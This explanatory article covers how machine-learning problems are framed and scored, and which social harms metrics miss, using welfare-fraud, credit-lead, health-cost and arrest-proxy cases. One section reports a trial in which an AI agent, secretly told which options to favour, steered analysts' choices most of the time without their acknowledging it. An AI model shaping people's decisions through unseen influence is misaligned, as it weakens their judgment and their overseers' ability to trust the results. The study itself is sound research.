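# Problem framing and performance metrics in machine learning, and the social harms they leave out

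## From a social goal to a model and a score

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. For example, a program given several years of benefit claims, marked to show which proved fraudulent, can produce a model that estimates how likely a new claim is to be fraudulent. Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use such models to help decide whom to lend to, interview, release or check.

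Problem framing, which much of the literature calls problem formulation, means turning a real-world goal into a task on which a model can train. This includes deciding what the model should predict. Somebody also has to choose a metric, a number computed from the model's outputs and used to judge it. A model can do very well on its metric while its use takes money from people who were owed it, serves some people badly, or spreads insulting ideas about them. Such damage is called social harm, whether it affects individuals, groups or society at large.

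### From a goal to a decision

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British welfare ministry, ran a fraud model in 2024–25 that clearly illustrates the sequence of choices. New claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance on their first payment. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP counted 1.4 million advances that year, worth £0.8 billion, and estimated that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of that total.

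The goal was to protect public money without delaying honest claimants. That is too broad to train a model on, so it has to be narrowed to a construct, the thing one cares about, which here is whether a request is fraudulent. But fraud depends partly on what a claimant knew and intended, which no database records. Training a model requires a target variable, the recorded quantity the model learns to predict. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the same tool, gives the target as the outcomes of past advance requests. Those outcomes are a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for an unmeasured construct.

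Choosing a target to represent a construct involves improvisation. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who made do with the data they had. They wanted a target that was valid, meaning that it captured the construct, but also simple, predictable, portable to other settings and affordable. When a target proved too hard to predict, they would swap it for another.

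The training data consists of past requests, each with its characteristics and recorded outcome. The learning program uses this data to produce a model that gives every new request a score, which in DWP's case is an estimated probability of fraud. Somebody sets a threshold, and requests that score above it go to staff for review, as Counsel magazine describes. An employee looks at the evidence and approves or declines the advance. This decision is the first step that affects the claimant, who gets the money that day, later, or not at all.

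In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) draw the process as a loop, because people respond to decisions and their responses change the world that the next dataset records.

DWP's use of such tools is still changing. In October 2026, it said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026) that it used no AI or machine-learning models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), it was testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

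### Counting right and wrong

A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of a flag, which makes four possible outcomes. A table of the four is a confusion matrix. Take 10,000 benefit claims (the numbers are invented), of which 200 are wrongful, and a model that flags 500 claims, 150 of them wrongful:

| | Claim is wrongful | Claim is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 150 true positives (TP) | 350 false positives (FP) |
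| Model does not flag it | 50 false negatives (FN) | 9,450 true negatives (TN) |

The common metrics are ratios of these counts and differ mostly in their denominators. The table compares the model with one that flags nobody. The base rate is a property of the population, so it is the same for both models.

| Quantity | Meaning | Formula | Flags nobody | Flags 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all claims that are wrongful | (TP + FN) / all | 2% | 2% |
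| Accuracy | Share of all claims the model gets right | (TP + TN) / all | 98% | 96% |
| True positive rate | Share of wrongful claims it flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of legitimate claims it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 3.6% |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are wrongful | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 30% |

The true positive rate also goes by the names recall and sensitivity.

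Accuracy ranks the useless model, which flags nobody, first. Compared with flagging nobody, each correct flag adds one to the number of correctly classified claims and each mistaken flag subtracts one. With 150 correct flags and 350 mistaken ones, the total falls from 9,800 to 9,600. Any set of flags that is wrong more often than right lowers accuracy, however much fraud it finds. Ranking models by accuracy assumes that missing a fraudulent claim is as bad as flagging a legitimate one, and a department that disagrees can weight the two mistakes differently.

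The other model finds three quarters of the wrongful claims, but it also sends 350 innocent people to investigation, so it is not clearly a good model. A press office could truthfully report that it wrongly flags under 4% of honest claimants, and a critic could as truthfully report that 70% of the people it flags are innocent. Both percentages come from the same 350 people, divided by the 9,800 legitimate claims in the first case and by the 500 flagged claims in the second.

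How far apart the two figures lie depends on the base rate. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give a formula for precision that brings this out. Writing π for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A base rate of 2% is realistic for some benefits and far too low for others. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpaid 2 in 100 State Pension claims, 3 in 100 claims for Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) and 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims. Those figures include honest mistakes by claimants and officials, so they are not fraud rates. If a model had the same true and false positive rates on all three benefits, its precision would be 30% for State Pension, 39% for Personal Independence Payment and 85%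 for Universal Credit. On Universal Credit it would also be more accurate than the model that flags nobody, at 92% against 79%. A real model's true and false positive rates would vary between benefits, because a wrongful pension claim and a wrongful Universal Credit claim look different. Still, an accuracy or precision figure is almost impossible to interpret without its base rate.

Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. A calibrated model is one whose predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies:

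P(claim is wrongful | score = s) = s, for every score s that the model gives

If a model is calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the claims it scores 0.3 should turn out to be wrongful. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores will help in choosing which claims to check. If 2% of the 10,000 claims were wrongful, a model that scored every claim 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but would give no reason to check one claim before another.

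In the worked example, the truth about each claim is given. In practice, someone has to determine it, and their mistakes carry over into the metric. DWP counted a referral as correct when an employee refused the payment. By that standard, the share of correct referrals was 2.9 times the share of refusals in a random sample that mixed high-risk and low-risk requests. The sample included low-risk requests because staff must examine some requests that the model passed over to learn how much fraud it missed. Without those checks, the true positive rate can only be guessed.

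A ratio like 2.9 also gives no idea of scale. In a December 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP reported that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. The department credited its wider set of controls with preventing far more fraud indirectly.

### Where harm enters unnoticed

Moving the threshold changes the four counts, so the harm of flagging too many people shows up in at least one metric, though perhaps not the one managers watch. Other steps in the chain can introduce harm without changing any metric.

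Developers choose the goal and construct before they have anything to count. Suppose DWP built a model to find overpaid State Pension claims. DWP estimates that in the year to March 2026 it overpaid pensioners by £230 million and underpaid them by £390 million. The model could score perfectly on every metric in the table while pensioners went on missing the larger sum, because it was built to find only overpayments.

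Errors in the target variable are harder to spot, since the model's predictions are also judged against it. Barocas and colleagues point out that biases in the target's definition, unlike those in other data, are "guaranteed to bias the predictions" relative to the construct it is meant to measure. Their example is the use of arrests as a measure of crime, which carries discriminatory policing into the model. Another well-known case is an American algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their medical need. In the DWP model, if an employee wrongly refused an honest person whom the model had flagged, the refusal was counted as a success. The department did take precautions. Staff saw no risk rating, did not know that a model had made the referral, and received low-risk requests mixed in with the rest. These precautions should stop staff from deferring to the model, but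 they help less when staff and model make the same mistake, which could easily happen when the model has learned from the department's earlier decisions.

A learning program has fewer examples of a minority group to learn from, and Barocas and colleagues point out that an overall error of 5% might conceal terrible performance for that group. DWP's figure of 2.9 hid a similar difference between groups. The model was 2.8 times as likely to flag claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, yet its flags on the older group were 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal as its flags on the younger group. DWP found these results inconsistent enough to retrain the model, though it judged the overall concern about unfair treatment to be minimal.

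Mistakes also differ in how much they harm the people affected. Claimants whom the DWP model flagged and staff then approved waited a median of one day longer than those who passed straight through. That is a mild harm, although the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. A crackdown on child benefit fraud by HMRC, the British tax authority, had more serious effects. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that HMRC had wrongly stripped 23,000 families of the benefit because data falsely showed that they had emigrated. According to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), a shortage of experienced staff had led to the removal of checks against payroll records. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reported that the watchdog also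 thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions. These errors came from faulty records, but if a learned model had made them, each family that wrongly lost its benefit would count as one false positive, the same as a claimant whose advance arrived a day late.

Acting on a model's predictions can improve its score. If a model predicts high crime in a district and the police send more officers there, they will make more arrests, and the prediction will look right whether or not it was. Barocas and colleagues add that those arrests may then enter the training data for the model's next version.

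### Kinds of social harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) provides a list of harms to look for, which none of the metrics above does. It draws on a review of 172 articles and frameworks, most of them from computing research, and sorts the harms into five kinds.

Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds resources, opportunities or information from groups that are already disadvantaged. A recruitment tool that ranks men's résumés above everyone else's does this. The benefits model in the worked example would also do this if its 350 mistaken flags fell mainly on one ethnic group and the investigations delayed its members' benefits.

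Quality-of-service harm means that a product works worse for some people because of who they are. Research in the review found speech recognition systems with a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Black speakers described changing how they talked to get a usable response.

A system causes representational harm when it stereotypes social groups, demeans them or leaves them out. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. The search didn't deny anyone a resource or opportunity, so a check on how a system distributes resources and opportunities would miss the harm.

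Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, or a person's privacy, health or control over their own life. In one case, a retailer used analytics to infer that a man's daughter was pregnant before he knew. The inference was correct, which shows that a model can cause harm without making an error.

Societal harms build up across institutions, cultures and the environment, often without a single identifiable incident. They include the energy and water used to train and run models, and the electronic waste. Metrics that count right and wrong predictions don't measure these harms.

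The categories overlap. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in roughly 80% of the articles, and a wrongly refused benefit can easily be both an allocative and an interpersonal harm. The list also does not measure how common each harm is. The researchers searched for "allocative harm" and "representational harm", which was bound to turn up work on those two. They relied mainly on academic literature, most of it written from a Eurocentric viewpoint, and left out the work of community advocates. They also warn that a ready-made list can draw practitioners' attention away from harms not on it.

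## Who decides what the model should predict

Several people usually decide what a model should predict: managers who want something from it, analysts who know the business, and data scientists who know what the data will support. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows one such group. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, and collected more than fifty interviews and 400 pages of field notes. The names in the paper are pseudonyms.

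### How "lead quality" became a credit score

CarCorp, a subsidiary of the company, sold leads to car dealers. Each lead was a record of a person who wanted a car loan but had a low credit score or little credit history. These people submitted their details, mostly online, so that dealers could contact them. Brian, a project manager, wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

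Nobody had settled what lead quality meant. Some staff thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, which depended on whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different approval rules, so one might finance someone another had turned away. The first plan was therefore to match each person with the dealer most likely to finance them.

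To train a matching model, the team needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little incentive to tell it whom they had approved, and few did. The data scientists advised the business team to start collecting these decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

They settled on credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions, so a good lead now meant a person with a high credit score. American law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, which people had no reason to give to a company that made no lending decisions. But CarCorp had approximate score ranges for about 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of its leads, and these had improved its predictions of who could get finance. The business team wondered whether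 machine learning could predict the range for everyone else.

The ranges came from several suppliers who divided the scale differently. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500, so the ranges overlapped and could not be used directly as categories. While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts found a shortcut. Market analysis and word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. Alex could then sort everyone into two categories, above 500 or below.

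Too many people fell in the 476–525 range, which included scores on both sides of the cutoff. Mistakes there mattered most, because the business wanted to find people just above the cutoff. Alex's models were at best slightly more accurate than a coin flip. He added free tax and income data for each postal area, which didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but Alex could not tell whether it would help until they had paid for it, and they decided against it. Two months later the project stopped.

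Alex blamed the data for the difficulty of sorting people around a credit score of 500. Ron, a business analyst, blamed the problem itself. He said that people with good credit are much alike, whereas people have bad credit for a thousand reasons, many of which no dataset captures. The teams had originally aimed to send dealers better leads, and sorting people around this score was the only way they could find to frame that aim with the data they had.

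### What the substitutions changed

Under the matching plan, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. A person with a credit score of 480 might suit a dealer who had financed similar people before. Under the credit-score plan, CarCorp would not send that person to any dealer, even one who had financed similar people. Dealers would also stop seeing such applicants, which could change whom they financed in future.

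Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was the fairer plan. It would have given borrowers more opportunities, but it would also have catered to dealers' existing preferences, including any prejudices. A credit-score rule might have led dealers to consider people unlike those they had financed before, but only people with scores above 500 would have benefited, and only if credit scores did not carry similar prejudices.

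The staff did not explicitly debate any of this. They discussed practical questions about whether the data existed, how to make the ranges consistent, and whether another dataset was worth its price. Passi and Barocas found that such constraints shaped the framing much more than anyone's ethical commitments did. The business relationship probably mattered too. Dealers were the paying customers, so "quality" meant quality to a dealer, and CarCorp's business staff and data scientists held the discussions without borrowers. No step looked like a decision about who should get a loan. Even the cut-off at 500, which would have excluded the most people, was introduced to fix untidy data.

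According to a 2017 white paper by Barocas and other colleagues, teams seldom re-examine such choices. They make many of them early and quickly, before they know whether the system will work.

This is a single project, which the researchers chose because the work of framing was especially visible in it, though they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company. CarCorp abandoned the model, so its effects on borrowers could only be inferred. The case is good evidence of how a framing can drift, but it doesn't show how often the drift hurts people.

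### One phase or the whole project

Practitioners' guides describe a more orderly process. The best known, the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), was published in 2000 and divides a project into steps. Such guides arose from a worry that people were applying algorithms blindly to whatever data they had. CRISP-DM's first step, "business understanding", consists of learning what the business wants and then "converting this knowledge into a data mining problem definition", but the guide gives very little guidance on how to do the conversion.

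CRISP-DM does tell teams to move back and forth between steps, and its widely copied diagram is a circle. Passi and Barocas object more narrowly that such guides treat framing mainly as an opening conversation in which managers and analysts look for the correct translation of an existing goal. They see framing as negotiated, because it depends on several people's judgment and on the data and methods available. They also see it as elastic, because the goal keeps its name while its practical meaning changes. CarCorp's goal remained "improving lead quality" throughout, but its meaning for a person with a score of 480 changed completely. An ethics review at the start of the project would have examined the matching plan and missed the cut-off at 500.

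This view also affects where to look for the source of a harm. Some American universities predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can gain more by splitting a $20,000 scholarship that would cover a poor student's tuition into four smaller ones for richer students, who pay the rest of their fees. One writer whom Passi and Barocas discuss blames the goal, because a university seeking the most diverse class with a given graduation rate would have picked different students. Another thinks data mining itself encourages universities to ask such questions. Passi and Barocas find both accounts incomplete because they skip the stage at which staff decide what makes a good student and how to weigh quality, cost and diversity. A bad goal can still determine much of the outcome in advance, but CarCorp's goal was harmless enough, and most of the ethical difference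 came from later choices.

Whatever target a team ends up with can produce unequal results in three ways, which Passi and Barocas take from earlier work by Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. Suppose an employer wants good sales staff and decides to predict applicants' sales figures:

- High sales may be more common in one group than another, so that even a perfect model favours that group. This can be defensible, but less so if a different target would serve the business equally well with a smaller gap. An employer could also choose a target precisely because it tracks race or sex.
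- The records may be less accurate for some groups, as with arrests and crime, and metrics computed from the same records will not show it.
- The available data may predict sales better for some groups than for others, so that the model makes more mistakes about the people it predicts badly.

### When an AI agent suggests the framing

Ron and Alex could debate the framing only with each other and their colleagues. Many analysts now also work with an AI agent, a program that writes and runs code on a user's instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's own agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. That suggests people still do most of the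 framing. However, a model classified the decisions from transcripts, which may show a user making a choice without showing how much the agent's advice shaped it.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, measured the effect of that advice in a randomised trial at Anthropic. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended whether to extend the service or end it. The cooperative's board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3 to 4%. But according to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), it never defined productivity, much as CarCorp had never defined quality. The analysts had to choose a measure and make three other decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice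 and expert judgment*, lists with the options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members of the cooperative |
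| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

Both options in each row are defensible, but the choice between them could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change whether the service met the board's standard. For each participant's every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers gave the agent this preference in instructions that participants could not see. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered, and switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it.

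Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), which also tests how language models frame prediction problems, reports a figure of 92% for the choice of productivity measure, the decision closest to choosing a target variable.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when participants had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent argued for the other.

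Participants mostly did not acknowledge this influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If an organisation asked its analysts who had chosen the measure, they would probably give a sincere but misleading answer.

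The researchers also used a coin flip to assign the agent's preference on the recommendation itself. That preference shifted the result by 17 percentage points, which could be chance in a trial this small (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the preferences assigned on the four earlier decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mostly through the choices about what to measure and how.

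Either option was reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake in itself, and working with it may have prevented other mistakes. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. But only eleven recruits worked without the agent, so 55% is six analyses. They had also chosen to work that way, so the two groups may have differed in other respects.

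The 86% probably overstates what happens in ordinary work. The researchers had told the agent to take a side, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other one. They used one task with synthetic data, and their participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Estimating the effect of a service differs from building a predictive model. Someone with Ron's knowledge of the trade might well resist more.

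Even without instructions, an agent favours some options over others. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers ran one without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many organisations rely on the same model, they could all adopt the same framing and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

It isn't clear how much expertise helps. In the trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家, though fifty people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, report a more encouraging result from twenty professionals who used an agent on the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked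 the agent's output, but finished less. The tasks may explain the difference, because an expert can catch an invalid solution, whereas yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost are both valid measures. As Cornelißen points out, a review that looks only for errors would miss that kind of choice.

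## Choosing the outcome to predict, and what a proxy hides

DWP evaluated its fraud model against the same kind of record used to train it, so the evaluation could count a wrongly refused claimant as a success. For the same reason, a model can score perfectly on its metrics while treating one group worse than another.

### How a biased proxy passes its tests

Suppose a hospital has a programme of extra nursing care and wants to offer it to the patients who need it most. It has no record of need, so it predicts what each patient will cost next year. Let N be a patient's need, counted here as the number of chronic conditions, and let C be the recorded cost:

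C = a × N

The factor a is the cost per condition, which is $1,000 in group A. Patients in group B see doctors less often when they are ill, so the cost for them is $800. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,000, a patient in group A needs four conditions to qualify, but a patient in group B needs five.

This happens even if the model predicts every patient's cost to the dollar. Say that each group has 100 patients with three conditions, 100 with four and 100 with five, and that the hospital would want everyone with four or more in the programme. The model's results then depend on what the hospital checks them against:

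| Checked against | Metric | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of $4,000 or more | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| | True positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| | False positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Four or more conditions | Accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| | True positive rate | 100% | 50% |
| | False positive rate | 0% | 0% |

Computing the metrics separately for each group shows no problem if the hospital computes them from cost. Checking calibration doesn't help either, because among patients with a predicted cost of s, the average cost is s in both groups. Their average need is s / a, which is s / 1,000 in group A and s / 800 in group B, so at every score the patients in group B have 25% more conditions. More data or a better learning method would not close this gap, since the model already predicts cost without error. Deleting group membership from the data would not close it either if membership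 could be predicted from past spending.

This is label bias, which means error in the recorded target (the "label") that differs systematically between groups. The difference between groups causes the harm here, because if a were $800 for everyone, cost would still rank patients correctly by need. Random errors in the record also matter less, because they tend to average out over thousands of training examples.

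### The health-cost algorithm

American health systems used an algorithm with this flaw to choose patients for real programmes. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's inputs, predictions and target, along with patients' health records. Outsiders rarely get such access to a commercial product.

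The programmes gave patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending for the next year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs, age, sex and past costs but not race. The large academic hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programmes and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured.

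Checked against cost, the algorithm looked fair. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The economist David Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, sets this as a puzzle for his students at MIT. He writes the calibration condition as

E[Y | X, R = B] = E[Y | X, R = W]

In words, patients with the same medical history X have the same expected outcome Y, whether their race R is Black or White. He then asks the students to guess the outcome Y, which is spending.

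Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The cause was that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, though more of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, the demands of work and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and patients' distrust of the health system as possible reasons, but did not establish how much each contributed. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care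 when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated a programme without the health gap. They swapped White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but a better target would not necessarily have produced it, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model can predict exactly.

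For a more realistic estimate, the researchers used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows what share of each outcome the patients in each model's top 3% accounted for, and what proportion of those patients were Black.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
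|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the other two, so a developer comparing their predictive performance could have justified choosing any of them. But the model that predicted chronic conditions put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the model that predicted total costs.

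Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

Cost was an understandable choice. The programmes aimed partly to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and sicker people cost more on average. Cost was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so a company that switched to predicting illness might have dropped in the ranking.

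After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop the new target further and include it in a future version.

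Even the improved figure depends on a proxy. The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) lists documented diagnosis as a proxy for disease, just as cost is a proxy for need. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the original gap was larger than the study found, and the 84% may overstate how much of that gap the new target removed.

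### Construct validity, and arrests as a measure of crime

Social scientists have long used the term construct validity for whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the idea to machine learning. They thought people in the field too often treated a construct and its record as the same thing. They distinguish validity from reliability, which concerns whether a measurement gives similar results when nothing has changed. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the following year, which is a failure of reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies their scheme to language models that judge the output of other systems, attributes unreliability to random errors and invalidity to systematic ones. Health costs, for example, could be perfectly reliable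 and still have label bias.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects:

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Sicker patients generally cost more |
| Content validity | Does the record cover the construct fully, and nothing else? | Cost reflects access to care as well as health |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | A teacher with excellent reviews received a low effectiveness score |
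| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | Only 18% of the patients selected by predicted cost were Black, fewer than racial differences in health would suggest |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not part of it? | Black and White patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Income, as a measure of social status, mostly fits the known link between low status and poor health |
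| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Black patients got less extra help than equally ill White patients |

Some researchers treat a target's validity as a matter of degree that critical reasoning has to support, not as a pass-or-fail test. Agreement with other measures can also mislead. A risk score trained on arrests will probably agree with other scores trained on arrests, but only because they all use the same proxy. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity still gets limited attention in evaluations of AI systems.

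Arrests are the second standard example of a doubtful target. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition counts innocent people whom the police arrest and leaves out offenders they never catch. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such a score can only make racist policing worse.

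In the earlier formula, N is now the number of offences, C the number of arrests, and a the chance that an offence leads to an arrest. For drug and traffic offences, where the police have a lot of choice about whom to stop, there is ample evidence that a is higher for racial minorities. Many researchers have therefore preferred arrests for violent crime, which they consider less biased.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents known to the police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. For robbery, the arrest rates were 36% and 19%. If those rates held everywhere, a perfect predictor of arrest would give a White person almost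 twice the score of a Black person who was equally likely to commit a robbery.

Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in the Nashville area. Black people made up 89% of the offenders in Memphis and 57% in Nashville, but within each area the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. Their data leave out unreported crimes, and some arrests may have been wrongful.

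The study shows that the direction of label bias can't be assumed, but it doesn't show that arrest data are fair to Black defendants. Arrests could overstate Black people's share of drug offending and understate their share of robbery, and a target that counts any new arrest combines the two errors. The error also depends on the type of offence. Police made arrests in about a quarter of rapes and roughly 70% of murders, so a model trained on arrests would severely underestimate the risk that some sex offenders pose.

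### When more information makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every recorded characteristic, or feature, that might help it predict. They expect useful features to improve the predictions and useless ones to do no harm. This expectation is broadly right if the target is the construct, or differs from it only by independent random noise. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proved that it can be wrong under label bias.

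The hospital example shows why. If the two groups are the same size, a model whose only feature is the number of conditions predicts the average of $900 per condition for everybody. It gets every patient's cost wrong but ranks all patients correctly by need, and a cut-off of $3,600 would admit everyone with four or more conditions. If the model is also given past spending, it can infer which patients have cheaper care. It then predicts costs perfectly, but a patient in group B again needs five conditions to rank level with a patient in group A who has four.

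The general result concerns a true outcome Y and a proxy Y′. One model predicts the proxy from the features X, and a fuller model also uses an extra feature Z. Let G be the reduction in mean squared error on the proxy from adding Z. Let K be the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome, among people with the same X. Then:

change in mean squared error on the true outcome = G − 2K

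A positive result means the fuller model is worse. G is never negative, because an extra feature cannot make the best possible prediction of the proxy worse. So if Z changes the predictions at all and K is zero or negative, adding Z increases the error on the true outcome.

When the prediction is linear in Z, the condition is simpler. Developers should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in X, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. Opposite signs guarantee harm, but by the same equation, a feature also does harm if both covariances are positive and its covariance with the proxy is more than twice its covariance with the true outcome.

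Policing can produce opposite signs. Consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed district. It takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, so that person has probably offended less and will probably offend less in future. But another arrest is more likely because the heavy policing continues. Among people with the same record, living in that district then predicts more arrests and less crime. This assumes that the district itself has little effect on behaviour. If crime is much more common there, including the district improves the predictions.

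Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They had records of new arrests but not of new crimes, so they simulated crime under a range of assumptions. Whether the district helped or hurt depended on the assumption. The arrest data can't show which assumption is correct, so a developer would have to draw on other knowledge of crime and policing.

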